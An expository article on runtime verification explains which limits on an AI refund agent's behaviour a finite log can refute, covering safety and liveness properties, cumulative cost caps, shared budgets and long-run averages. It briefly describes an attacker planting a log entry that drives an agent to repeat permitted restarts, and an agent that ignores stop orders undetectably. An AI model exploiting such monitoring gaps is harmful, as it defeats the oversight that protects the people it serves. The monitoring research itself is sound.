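# Which limits on an AI system's long-run behaviour can a finite record refute?

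## Traces, prefixes, and the split into safety and liveness

Runtime verification is the part of computer science concerned with checking a system while it runs. A monitor is a procedure that reads a record of the system's steps one by one, compares the record with a stated requirement and reports one of three verdicts: refuted, confirmed or undecided. According to Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, the undecided verdict arises partly because these systems typically run without end, while a monitor only ever has a finite piece of the run.

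A finite record can refute some requirements about a whole run but not others, however long the record is and however badly the system has behaved in it. The theory for distinguishing the two kinds came from work in the 1970s and 1980s on programs in which several processes run at once. It applies to any system whose behaviour can be written down as a sequence of steps.

### An agent that pays refunds

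Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for an online shop, and each step of its work adds one entry to a log. The entry records what the agent did (paid a refund, corrected an earlier one, asked a person for approval, or nothing) and a cost between 0 and 1 for money wrongly paid at that step. If the largest refund the agent may pay is $1,000, wrongly paying $200 costs 0.2 and a correct refund costs 0. Correcting a wrong refund adds a new entry but doesn't reduce the costs already logged. We also assume that the log is accurate, which is a strong assumption in practice.

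The shop might impose a cumulative cap, requiring that the agent's total costs over its whole run never exceed a fixed number B, say 50. It might instead limit the agent's long-run average loss to 0.01 per step. Or it might allow mistakes but require eventual recovery, meaning that the agent repairs every wrong refund at some later time, with no deadline. All three limits apply to the whole run, and a manager with last month's log has seen only its beginning.

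### Traces, properties and verdicts

A trace is the infinite sequence of steps a system takes, as a monitor would record it. For the refund agent, it is an endless list of log entries with costs c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on. A prefix is the finite part of a trace observed so far, such as the first 5,000 entries. A property is the set of traces that meet a requirement. The cumulative cap is the set of all traces with c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + … ≤ 50. Two differently worded requirements define the same property if the same traces meet both.

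Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, provides two operators for writing properties. "Always p" holds of a trace if p is true at every step, as in "always, the cost of the step is below 0.5". "Eventually p" holds if p is true at some step, however late, as in "eventually, the agent refunds order 17". The operators can be nested, and their order matters. An agent that errs at every hundredth step and nowhere else satisfies "always eventually, the cost is 0", because another clean step always lies ahead, but violates "eventually always, the cost is 0", because the errors never stop. Eventual recovery also combines the operators, as in "always, if the agent pays a wrong refund, then eventually it repairs that refund".

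Suppose now that the shop forbids refunding order 17 twice. Once the log shows a second refund, nothing the agent does later can make the trace acceptable. That log is a bad prefix, meaning that every continuation violates the property, so the log refutes it. A good prefix confirms the property because every continuation satisfies it. For "eventually, the agent refunds order 17", any log that contains the refund is a good prefix. Both verdicts are final, because any continuation of a longer log is also a continuation of the shorter log it extends. Many prefixes are neither good nor bad. Some properties have prefixes, known in the literature as ugly, after which no further finite observation can confirm or refute the property.

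In "good prefix" and "bad prefix", the adjectives describe only the verdict on the property. For the property "eventually, the agent overpays a customer", a log that contains an overpayment is a good prefix because it shows that the property holds. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) prefer the neutral term "definitive prefix" and remark that it carries no moral judgement.

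"Every continuation" here means every sequence of entries that one could write down, including those this agent would never produce. If the agent's code has no way to refund order 17, an engineer who has read the code knows that "eventually, the agent refunds order 17" will fail. The log alone can never show this, because a refund entry could follow any log. Lamport (2025) makes the same point in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* about the property that a variable eventually equals 42. No finite part of a run refutes that property, though someone who knows which program produced the run can often tell at once that it is false.

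### Why the traces are infinite

Every actual log is finite, but Amjad and colleagues argue that only the observation has ended, so an endless trace can still model the run. The first 5,000 entries are part of a longer run, and a logic that treats them as a completed run gives wrong verdicts. Under such a logic, "eventually, the agent repairs refund 12" would be false of any log without the repair, even if the repair arrives in entry 5,001.

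Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, adds a practical reason. Engineers want to make claims about the whole lifespan of critical systems, and some of these systems stay on until they physically break. With no fixed end date there is no natural number of steps at which to cut the model off. (A known end date changes the situation a good deal.)

Runs that stop can be padded to fit the scheme. Alpern and Schneider extend a terminating run by repeating its final state forever (*Defining Liveness*, 1985). For a log of costs, the padding should be idle entries of cost 0, because repeating a final entry of cost 0.2 would keep adding cost after the agent had stopped.

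Using only infinite traces means assuming that another entry always comes. Amjad and colleagues compare their framework with one in which a property may contain finite traces as well as infinite ones. A monitor can reach verdicts on fewer properties there, because it cannot count on a next entry. Their extreme case is a system with only one possible entry. If all traces are infinite, "that entry repeats forever" can be confirmed before anything is observed, but if the system may halt at any moment, no finite log can settle it.

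### From Lamport's distinction to a definition

Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) introduced the words "safety" and "liveness" to the study of programs. It described a safety property as one stating that something will not happen, and a liveness property as one stating that something must happen. Its main example of safety was a buffer that holds a limited number of messages. One process adds messages and another removes them, and the paper proved that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never removes from an empty one. Its example of liveness was that a program terminates if its input is correct.

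Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, explains where the distinction between safety and liveness came from. In 1967, Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that an ordinary program gives the right answer if it stops, and that it does stop. Few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so both notions needed generalising. The first became safety, which concerns what a program is allowed to do, and the second became liveness, which concerns what it must eventually do.

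Safety and liveness also require different proofs. One usually proves safety by finding an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. One typically proves liveness by finding a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. Liveness proofs also need assumptions that safety proofs can do without. In the 1977 paper, Lamport allowed runs in which one process takes every step and the others never move, and a liveness proof has to exclude such runs.

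All this was informal. Lamport defined safety rigorously in 1984, and a year later Alpern and Schneider published the definitions now in general use. In what follows, αβ denotes the trace that begins with the finite prefix α and continues with the infinite sequence β.

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a prefix α such that αβ lies outside P for every β. In other words, every violation has a bad prefix.
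- P is a liveness property if for every finite prefix α there is some β such that αβ lies in P. In other words, P has no bad prefix.

"The agent never pays order 17 twice" is a safety property, because any trace that violates it contains a second payment at a specific entry. "Eventually, the agent refunds order 17" is a liveness property, because one can append the refund to any finite log.

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same definitions with a "ghost monitor" that watches a trace and keeps a list of the verdicts still possible, true or false. If the trace violates a safety property, the monitor removes "true" from the list after finitely many steps. For a liveness property, the monitor never removes "true", even if the trace violates the property.

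The definitions are less symmetrical than the slogans. Alpern and Schneider point out that the bad thing a safety property forbids must happen at an identifiable point and be impossible to remedy. The good thing a liveness property demands need not happen at any one point and can be an endless series of events, as when a process must make progress infinitely often.

Alpern and Schneider argue that no more permissive definition of liveness would work, because if some prefix ruled out every satisfying continuation, that prefix would be a bad thing the property forbids, and the property would be partly a safety property. They also tried narrower definitions. One of them, "absolute liveness", requires that any trace satisfying the property still satisfies it when attached to the end of any prefix. This definition is hard to defend because it excludes guaranteed service, "every request eventually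 receives service". A trace with no requests and no service satisfies that property, but attaching it to a log that ends in an unserved request produces a trace that violates it. Alpern and Schneider concede that no proof could show a formal definition to be the correct one, because "good thing" and "bad thing" were never precise ideas.

A proof that a program eventually terminates is useful even though it sets no time limit. Lamport acknowledges that the program might take a billion years, longer than anyone could wait, so in theory the guarantee is worthless. But termination is easier to prove than a time limit, and a program that never terminates will miss any limit. Working out why the program must terminate also helps the engineer judge whether it will finish soon enough.

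### Every property is a safety property and a liveness property combined

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, the shop might require the agent to pay order 17, but only after a person has approved the payment. A payment without approval is a bad prefix, so the requirement is not a liveness property. An agent that waits forever also violates the requirement, but no prefix of its trace proves the violation, so the requirement is not a safety property either. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

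The proof uses the safety closure of P, written cl(P), which is the set of traces that have no bad prefix for P. Equivalently, a trace belongs to cl(P) if each of its prefixes has some continuation in P. The closure contains every trace in P and may contain others. In an example from Lamport's book, the property is that a counter starts at 0, goes up by 1 at a time and eventually halts. Its closure also contains the run in which the counter goes up forever, because each prefix of that run can be continued to a halt.

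The closure cl(P) is itself a safety property. By definition, a trace outside cl(P) has a prefix α that is bad for P. Every trace that begins with α is therefore outside cl(P), so α is also a bad prefix for cl(P). The closure is also the smallest safety property that contains P. If Q is any safety property containing P, a trace outside Q has a prefix that is bad for Q. That prefix is also bad for P, because Q contains P, so the trace is outside cl(P) too.

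For the other half, let L be the union of P with the complement of cl(P). Then L is a liveness property because every finite prefix α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α lies in P, it also lies in L. If none does, α is bad for P, so every trace beginning with α falls outside cl(P) and therefore lies in L.

Now intersect the two. A trace in both cl(P) and L is in cl(P), so it cannot have entered L through the complement of cl(P), and must have entered through P. Conversely, every trace in P lies in both sets. Therefore

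P = cl(P) ∩ L,

which is the theorem. Amjad and colleagues have since proved it by a different route, splitting the complement of P first, and checked their proof by computer in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

For order 17, the closure is "the agent never pays order 17 before approval". The set L contains the traces in which the agent pays after approval and those in which it pays without approval, so L is "eventually, the agent pays order 17". A monitor can refute the closure but not L.

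The same paper contains two further results. The first is that the set of all traces is the only property that is both a safety and a liveness property, because a liveness property has no bad prefixes, and a safety property without bad prefixes has no violations. The second is that if at least two different entries are possible, every property P is also the intersection of two liveness properties. Let A be the set of traces that end in one entry repeated forever, and B the set that end in a different entry repeated forever. Both are liveness properties, and they remain so when the traces of P are added to each. Since A and B have no trace in common, the intersection of the two enlarged sets is P.

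A record may be able to refute a set of requirements together even if no record can refute any of them alone. Take "from some point on, the agent approves every claim" and "from some point on, the agent rejects every claim". No log can refute either requirement alone, but they cannot both hold, so a monitor can reject the pair before the first entry. Gordon Plotkin, whose topological account of safety and liveness is used in the theorem's original proof, disliked the definition of liveness for this reason. By contrast, joining any safety properties with "and" gives another safety property.

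### Traces as points in a space

Plotkin's account treats traces as points that are close together if they share a long prefix. In the version Amjad and colleagues use, traces that agree on exactly their first n entries lie at distance 2⁻ⁿ, so two logs that first differ at entry 11 are 1/1,024 apart. Only exact agreement counts, so two logs whose first entries differ by one cent are at the maximum distance, 1.

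In such a space, a set is closed if it contains every point that its members approach arbitrarily closely. Members of P approach a trace σ arbitrarily closely when, for every n, some trace in P shares the first n entries of σ. This means that every prefix of σ has a continuation in P or, equivalently, that σ has no bad prefix. So P is closed exactly when it contains every trace without a bad prefix, which is the contrapositive of the definition of safety.

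"Eventually, the agent refunds order 17" fails the test. The agent could idle until entry 10 and then refund the order, or idle until entry 100, or entry 1,000, and so on. Each of these traces satisfies the property, but they converge to the trace in which the agent idles forever, which violates it.

A set is dense if every point of the space has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. For example, most real numbers can't be written with finitely many decimal digits, but the numbers that can are dense among the reals because every real number has some of them arbitrarily close to it. For traces, P is dense if every finite prefix of every trace is also the prefix of some member of P, and a property that is dense in this sense is called a liveness property. A finite record can't show that a trace violates such a property, because some trace that satisfies it begins with the same record.

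The theorem can be pictured here as well. The safety closure is P together with the missing part of its edge, like a disc drawn without its bounding circle and then given one. The liveness property L is the whole space without that missing edge, so the overlap of the two is exactly P.

### "Safety" as a technical term

These terms don't measure harm. The newsletter Computer Things gives "We never go above the rate limit" as a typical safety property. A service that exceeds its limit by one request has permanently violated that property, quite possibly without harming anyone. "The agent never misspells a customer's name" is also a safety property.

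"If a person orders the agent to stop, it eventually stops" is a liveness property. If an agent violates it, giving the order does not halt the agent, yet at every moment the log is compatible with an agent that is about to obey. A liveness property can also require an unwelcome event. For example, "Eventually, the agent empties the shop's bank account" meets Alpern and Schneider's definition.

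## Cumulative caps and the prefix that shows a violation

Under the shop's cumulative cap, the refund agent's costs may never add up to more than B = 50. The cap is a safety property as long as no entry has a negative cost, because every trace that breaks it then has a bad prefix. A monitor can find that prefix by adding up the log.

### Why a broken cap always shows

Let Sₙ = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ be the running total after n entries. No cost is negative, so the running totals never fall, and the total cost of the whole trace is their least upper bound (or infinity, if they grow without limit). If a trace breaks the cap, its total cost is more than B, so some Sₙ must also be more than B. The first n entries are then a bad prefix, because any later entries add zero or more and every continuation has a total of at least Sₙ. Every trace that breaks the cap has such a prefix, so "total cost at most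 B" is a safety property.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses the same fact in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions to take. The paper replaces one cap on the whole sum with an equivalent set of caps, one on each of the infinitely many partial sums.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays $200 at every hundredth entry and makes no other mistakes. Each mistake adds 0.2 to the running total. At entry 25,000 the agent makes its 250th mistake and the total reaches exactly 50, which the cap allows. The next mistake, at entry 25,100, brings it to 50.2. Those 25,100 entries are the shortest bad prefix of this trace. Even if the agent then made no mistakes for ten years, the total would stay at 50.2, above the cap.

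The proof does not bound the length of the bad prefix. An agent that makes the same $200 mistake once every million entries first exceeds the cap at entry 251 million.

A log that stays within the cap doesn't show that the whole run will stay within it. Suppose the total is 12 after a million entries. The run satisfies the cap if the agent idles from then on, but violates it if each of the next 39 entries adds 1, bringing the total to 51. Even a log with a total of 0 could be followed by 51 such entries. No prefix of an unending run can therefore confirm the cap while the total can keep rising, though a prefix may be able to confirm the cap if the run has a known end date.

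The log with a total of 50.2 confirms the opposite requirement, "the total exceeds 50", and no log can refute it. Computer scientists call the complement of a safety property a co-safety property. Every trace that satisfies a co-safety property has a good prefix, a finite beginning that confirms the property however the trace continues.

### "At most B" and "less than B"

The proof depends on the cap allowing a total equal to B. Suppose the shop instead requires a total strictly less than B, and the agent's costs are B/2, B/4, B/8 and so on. After n entries the running total is B − B/2ⁿ, so the agent could still finish below B by making no more mistakes. The total over the whole trace is exactly B, which violates the requirement, but the violation has no bad prefix. The strict cap is therefore not a safety property.

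Since no entry in the shop's log costs more than 1, a cap of 50 needs a slightly longer example. The agent could make 49 wrongful payments of $1,000, followed by others of $500, $250, $125 and so on.

The strict cap isn't a liveness property either, because any log whose total has reached B refutes it. Its safety closure is "every running total is less than B". The closure adds only the traces whose running totals approach B without ever reaching it, which are the violations a monitor misses.

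The problem disappears if there is a smallest positive cost. If the shop pays in whole cents, every positive cost is at least 0.00001. Infinitely many such costs would have an infinite total, so a trace with a finite total has only finitely many positive costs, and its running total reaches the final value at the last of them. A trace that totals exactly 50 therefore reaches 50 at a particular entry, and the log up to that entry is a bad prefix. In whole cents, "less than 50" means the same as "at most 49.99999". Many formal models have a smallest positive cost built in. *QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) analyses quantitative automata by computer. These automata have finitely many states and transitions, and each transition carries a rational number, so only finitely many different costs can occur.

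The difficulty returns with a discounted sum, in which later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 2, the first cost counts in full, the second counts half, and the third a quarter. An endless series of costs of 1 then adds up to 2. This violates the cap "less than 2", but no prefix shows the violation, even though no positive cost is smaller than 1. In *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) accordingly classify the discounted cap "at most v" as a safety property and "less than v" as a co-safety property.

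In exchange, a log can confirm a discounted cap. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 2, everything after the tenth entry adds at most 1/512. A log of ten entries with a discounted total of 1.5 therefore confirms that the total will stay below 1.6. This works only because the agent's later mistakes add almost nothing to the total, which is probably not what a shop wants from a cap on losses.

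### When repairs subtract from the total

So far, the log has kept the cost of a wrong refund even after the shop corrects it. The shop could instead log recovered money as a negative cost. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) uses negative costs for a car whose budget is its fuel, which driving uses up and refuelling restores. With negative costs, the running total can fall, so it matters whether the shop limits the final net total or the net total at every step.

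The requirement "the net total ends up at most 50" is a liveness property. If repairs can be of any size, it has no bad prefix, because the agent can always bring the total down later. After a log with a net total of 400, for example, the agent could recover 350 in one entry and then idle, which leaves the total at 50. If the size of each repair is limited, the agent can still make 350 repairs of 1 on an unending run. There is also no bad prefix if the agent can't recover more than it wrongly paid, since full recovery would bring the net total down to 0.

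It is also ambiguous when the net total never settles. If the total swings between 49 and 51 forever, its upper limit is 51 and its lower limit is 49, so the verdict depends on which limit the shop chooses. *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games* (2024) considers both limits, each with a strict and a non-strict threshold, and places all these requirements on the second or third level of the Borel hierarchy, whereas safety properties are on the first. The hierarchy ranks sets by how many rounds of countable unions and intersections are needed to build them from simple ones.

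"The net total never exceeds 50 at any step" is a safety property despite the repairs. If a trace violates it, the total exceeds 50 at some entry, and no later repair can undo that violation. *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (2022) also classifies the similar energy objective as a safety objective. Under that objective, a resource level can rise and fall but must never drop below zero, like the unspent part of the shop's budget.

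The two requirements are equivalent if no cost is negative. If costs can be negative, a single mistake can violate one requirement but not the other. Suppose a wrong refund takes the net total from 49.9 to 50.1, the agent recovers the money in the next entry, and nothing else ever goes wrong. The total ends up within the limit of 50 but exceeds it along the way. Which requirement the shop needs depends on whether a temporary excess does damage. McMahan and Zhu impose the budget at every step because a car can't run on fuel added later. Similarly, a shop with a reserve of exactly $50,000 for wrong refunds can't cover one with money it will recover later.

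If the agent can recover only part of a wrong refund, a prefix of the log can prove some violations but not others. Suppose it can recover at most 80% of any wrong refund. Once it has wrongly paid more than $250,000, more than $50,000 is gone for good, and the log refutes even the requirement that the net total end up at most $50,000. An agent that wrongly pays $100,000 and never tries to recover any of it also violates this requirement, but no prefix proves that it does.

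*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes charging AI agents for the loss that remains after compensation, recovery and revocation. This loss isn't known in advance, so the charge for each action is a high-percentile estimate. A cancelled draft order gets a far smaller charge than a signed long-term contract. The system returns the charge if the agent cancels the action, so the total charge can fall, but the limit applies at every step and a log can still show a violation.

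### The remaining budget as part of the state

A cap concerns the whole history, but a monitor doesn't have to store the history. It can keep one number, the remaining budget bₙ = B − Sₙ, which starts at B and drops by the cost of each new entry:

bₙ₊₁ = bₙ − cₙ₊₁.

The agent respects the cap exactly when bₙ ≥ 0 for every n. In the example with a $200 mistake every hundred entries, the remaining budget is 0.2 after entry 24,900, 0 after entry 25,000 and −0.2 after entry 25,100. If the description of the system's state includes this number, the cap becomes a condition on single states: the remaining budget must not be negative. An engineer can then try to prove that this condition is an invariant by showing that no step the agent can take leads from a non-negative budget to a negative one. Tracking the remaining budget also works for a net total that must stay within B at every step.

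Sootla and colleagues use it to train agents. They add the remaining budget to what the agent observes and impose an infinite penalty in any state where the budget is negative. An agent that minimises the resulting objective stays within the cap whenever possible. Since infinite numbers are awkward to compute with, they substitute a large finite penalty and prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite version as the penalty grows. Because the cap enters only as the starting budget, an agent trained from random starting budgets can learn to handle a range of caps.

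*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) adds a "remaining damage budget" to the state and argues that this is all the agent needs from its record of past damage to choose well. Without this number, an agent can lose value. Suppose the budget is 1, the agent's opening move does 0 or 1 unit of damage by chance, and it may then take a valuable action that does 1 unit. An agent that knows its running total takes the action whenever the opening move did no damage, while one that doesn't must always decline or risk breaking the cap. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss of value can be arbitrarily large even with one state, two actions and two steps.

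They also prove that finding the best plan under a cap is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions and fixed whole-number costs, because the task contains the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. Checking the cap takes only one subtraction per entry.

An agent that hasn't exceeded its cap can still reach a state where every available action would use more than its remaining budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore computes in advance which combinations of state and remaining budget still allow the agent to finish safely.

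Much of the work on constrained reinforcement learning limits only the expected total, the average over possible runs. An agent whose total is 0 in half its runs and 100 in the other half has an expected total of 50, so it meets a cap of 50 on the expected total but exceeds 50 in half its runs. A cap on the expected total constrains the probabilities of traces, so no single trace satisfies or violates it, and it is not a property in the sense used here.

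Adding a running sum to the state doesn't turn every limit into a condition on single states. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adds a counter for a constraint on a long-run average. The counter is positive when violations have accumulated and negative when the agent has a surplus. A positive value calls for a penalty but doesn't settle whether the agent breaks the long-run limit, because the agent can offset the violations later.

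### Why checking each step alone is not enough

A shop could also limit the cost of each mistake, for instance to 0.2 per entry. That is a safety property too, and the first entry that costs more than 0.2 refutes it. But the agent that wrongly pays $200 at every hundredth entry satisfies this limit forever, although it breaks the cumulative cap at entry 25,100. Tightening the limit only postpones the breach. If every mistake costs 0.01, the 5,001st breaks the cap. On an unending run, only a limit of zero per entry guarantees that the cap holds.

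*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can cause harm through actions that are each permitted. The attacker plants a log entry that leads an AI agent to restart a service it has permission to restart. Each restart passes the check on single actions, but enough of them keep the service down. The paper's system therefore distinguishes a limit per action, such as $200 per transfer, from a limit on the total, such as three emails in one task. For a limit on the total, it adds each proposed call to the running count before comparing the sum with the limit.

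Some of the system's other thresholds limit quantities such as the number of tool calls, and by default they start at the 95th percentile of harmless past runs. When the agent would exceed one, the system asks it to reconsider and raises the threshold by half, so a threshold of 20 calls would become 30, then 45. This avoids repeatedly interrupting the agent at the same level of activity, but these thresholds are not caps in the sense of the proof, because no fixed number B limits the total.

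Per-action limits fail more badly when many agents share one budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated fifty purchasing agents, each allowed orders of up to $50,000, at a firm willing to risk up to $250,000 over a trading day. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. The per-order limits and a rate limit on each agent let every purchase through, and the firm exceeded its overall limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. A shared running balance kept the firm within its limit in every run.

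The two controls differ partly in record-keeping. No single agent's log would have shown a problem, because the sum is visible only in a trace that contains all fifty agents' entries. The shared balance also limited an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into many small orders. The limits on single orders let the full amount through, while the shared balance let through $459,000 however finely the attacker divided the transfer.

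Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply a shared budget within a single agent's workflow. They record the accumulated cost in the state and compare the remaining budget with an estimate of the next step's cost that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Their cost includes a risk score from a language model. A log of these scores can prove that their total exceeds B, but whether the actual harm exceeds B depends on how good the scores are. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge the same limitation in their ledger, which guarantees a limit only on declared charges. Actual losses can exceed that limit if the prices are out of date or ignore correlations between losses.

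### The ghost monitor and the total as a quantity

One can also ask what a log shows about the total, rather than whether the trace breaks a fixed cap B. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extended the theory to such questions, and Boker and colleagues developed it further. A quantitative property assigns a value to every trace, such as its total cost. For these properties, the ghost monitor tracks the values that are still possible, as it tracked the possible verdicts for yes-or-no properties.

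After 10,000 entries, the eventual total for the agent that makes a $200 mistake every hundred entries could be anything from $20,000 to infinity. This minimum rises with each mistake. At entry 25,100 it passes $50,000, and the ghost monitor rejects the claim "the total is at most $50,000". The monitor never rejects "the total is at least $1,000,000", even if the agent makes no further mistakes, because more mistakes always remain possible.

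Boker and colleagues define two kinds of quantity by the claims that a prefix can refute:

- A quantity is safe if every wrong claim of the form "the value is at least v" has a prefix that refutes it.
- A quantity is co-safe if every wrong claim of the form "the value is at most v" has a prefix that refutes it.

Total cost is co-safe under these definitions, although the yes-or-no property "total cost at most B" is a safety property. This is because the definitions treat higher values as better. In the yes-or-no case, "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0, so claiming that a trace satisfies a property means claiming that its value is at least 1. A property is a safety property if, whenever such a claim is wrong, some prefix of the trace refutes it. The general definition of "safe" also uses "at least" claims. But lower costs are better, so the shop wants to test an "at most" claim.

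Boker and colleagues prove that reversing the order of the values makes safe quantities co-safe and co-safe quantities safe. One can therefore get a safe quantity by measuring the remaining budget, B minus the total cost, instead of the total cost. The remaining budget is at least 0 exactly when the total is at most B. They also prove that when any two values can be compared, as costs can, a quantity is co-safe exactly when "at most v" is a safety property for every v.

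They also prove that a quantity is co-safe exactly when it is the least upper bound of values computed from the prefixes. Total cost is therefore co-safe when no cost is negative, because it is the least upper bound of the running totals. Their example is the longest wait between a request and the system's response, since the longest wait so far never decreases.

| Quantity | Can a prefix refute every wrong "at least v"? | Can a prefix refute every wrong "at most v"? | Term |
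|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, no negative costs | No | Yes | Co-safe |
| Remaining budget, B minus total cost | Yes | No | Safe |
| Longest wait for a response | No | Yes | Co-safe |
| Shortest wait for a response | Yes | No | Safe |
| Discounted total of bounded costs | Yes | Yes | Both |

*Weighted safety* (Weiner, Hasson and colleagues, 2013) applies the word "safe" to costs the other way round. It calls a cost function v-safe if every sequence that costs at least v has a prefix whose extensions all cost at least v. In other words, whenever the claim "the cost is less than v" is false, some prefix refutes it, so "safe" here means that a strict upper limit is refutable.

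Boker and colleagues prefer "at least" and "at most" to "more than" and "less than" because total cost would not be co-safe under the strict versions. Suppose co-safety required a prefix to refute every wrong claim that the total is less than v. When v is the true total, the running total would have to reach v after finitely many entries, and with costs of B/2, B/4, B/8 and so on it never does.

All these claims include a specific number. The ghost monitor can never reject the claim that the total is finite, with no number given, because the agent could idle forever after any log and the total would stay finite.

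## Long-run averages and eventual recovery: why no finite record refutes them

The shop also limits the refund agent's long-run average loss to 0.01 per entry and requires it to repair every wrong refund eventually. The agent can violate both requirements without its log ever containing a bad prefix, so a monitor could run forever without reporting the violation.

### Upper and lower averages

The running average after n entries is Aₙ = Sₙ/n, where Sₙ is the running total. If Aₙ approaches a single value as n grows, that value is the long-run average. The agent that wrongly pays $200 at every hundredth entry has a long-run average of 0.2/100 = 0.002. This meets the limit of 0.01, although the agent's total cost grows without end and eventually exceeds any cumulative cap.

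The running average doesn't always converge. For example, it never does if the agent keeps alternating between harmful blocks, in which every entry counts as 1, and harmless blocks, in which every entry counts as 0, with each block twice as long as the one before.

| Block just finished | Entries so far | Total cost | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 harmless | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
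| 4 harmful | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 harmless | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 harmful | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 harmless | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 64 harmful | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

The running average is exactly 1/3 at the end of every harmless block and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the harmful ones. It keeps swinging because the latest block always makes up slightly more than half of the log. If the blocks were of equal length, each new block would make up a smaller share of the log than the last, so the average would settle at 1/2.

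The upper long-run average, lim sup Aₙ, is the highest value that the running average keeps coming arbitrarily close to, however late in the trace. The lower long-run average, lim inf Aₙ, is the lowest such value. The two are equal exactly when the running average settles. Here they are 2/3 and 1/3. With faster-growing blocks they can be as far apart as 1 and 0. This happens if the blocks have 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 entries and so on, because the blocks become arbitrarily long relative to everything before them.

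If the shop limits the long-run average to 0.5, whether the agent with doubling blocks passes depends on which average the shop means. The upper average is at most 0.5 if, for each value above 0.5, such as 0.51 or 0.501, the running average eventually stays below that value. The lower average is at most 0.5 if the running average keeps returning below each such value, even if it spends longer and longer stretches above them in between. A shop that wants to limit its losses presumably means the upper average.

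### Any log can still lead to any average

For any log with n entries and a total of S, if every later entry is 0, the running average after m more entries is S/(n + m), which tends to 0 as m grows. If every later entry is 1, the running average is (S + m)/(n + m), which tends to 1. Both traces begin with the same log, but for any limit c strictly between 0 and 1, the first trace satisfies "the long-run average is at most c" and the second violates it.

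So no log can refute or confirm the limit. Because this is also true of every extension of a log, every prefix is ugly, including the empty one. The argument holds for both upper and lower averages, because both running averages converge.

Suppose the agent wrongly pays $1,000 at each of its first 10,000 entries. The shop has lost $10 million, the running average is 100%, and entry 51 already refuted the cumulative cap of 50. If the next 990,000 entries are clean, the total is still 10,000 wrong payments, but the log now has a million entries, so the running average is 1%. At a limit of 1%, 99 clean entries offset one wrong payment.

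The agent doesn't have to be perfect afterwards. If it loses 0.005 per entry from entry 10,001 onwards, the running average falls to 1% after another 1,980,000 entries and keeps falling towards 0.5%. That limit is the long-run average, and it would be the same without the first 10,000 entries.

Even a limit of 0 has no bad prefix, and an agent can meet it while continuing to make mistakes forever. If the agent wrongly pays $1,000 at entries 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number, it makes only 1,000 mistakes in its first million entries, and the running average tends to 0. Similarly, in a game from *Mean-payoff Games with Partial Observation* (Hunter, Pauly and colleagues, 2018), a player must make a costly move infinitely often but keep the average cost at 0. It can do this by waiting one step longer each time. A player with finite memory can't, because it eventually repeats a fixed cycle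 of moves, and a cycle that contains the costly move has an average above 0.

These examples work because the beginning of a trace doesn't affect its long-run average. *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games* calls a requirement prefix-independent if adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether a trace meets it. Limits on the long-run average are prefix-independent, but the cumulative cap of 50 is not, because an agent that has already lost 40 can lose less from then on than one that has lost nothing.

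Boker and colleagues prove that every prefix-independent property is both live and co-live. For a yes-or-no requirement, "live" means that no prefix is bad, and "co-live" means that no prefix is good. The proof for such requirements assumes that some trace satisfies the requirement and some trace violates it. Because the requirement is prefix-independent, any log followed by the satisfying trace satisfies it, and any log followed by the violating trace violates it.

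The main example is average response time, the average number of clock ticks between a request and the system's answer. After any log, the system could leave the next request unanswered while the clock ticks forever, which makes the average infinite. It could also answer every request immediately from then on, which brings the average to 0. Every value in between is also possible. The ghost monitor can therefore never reject a claim that the average is at least v, or at most v, for any positive number v.

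The average wait can grow without limit even if the system answers every request, as it does when the waits are 1 tick, 2 ticks, 3 ticks and so on. If the shop requires that no customer waits longer than 100 ticks and that the average wait is at most 5, a single wait of more than 100 ticks refutes the whole requirement. A log with no such wait can't refute it, whatever the average so far.

Accepting a less precise answer doesn't solve the problem for long-run averages. Henzinger and colleagues define an approximate version of safety, in which the ghost monitor may fail to reject a wrong claim that is off by less than a fixed error. This helps with a discounted total, because the range of possible values narrows as the log grows. For a long-run average, the range is still 0 to 1 however long the log is, so the permitted error would have to be as wide as the whole range.

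### Four forms of eventual recovery

"The agent eventually recovers" can mean several things. Call a wrong refund outstanding until the agent repairs it, and call a state good if no wrong refund is outstanding. The shop might require any of the following:

- The agent repairs a wrong refund at least once.
- The agent repairs every wrong refund at some later time.
- Good states recur forever, so another one always lies ahead.
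- From some time on, every state is good.

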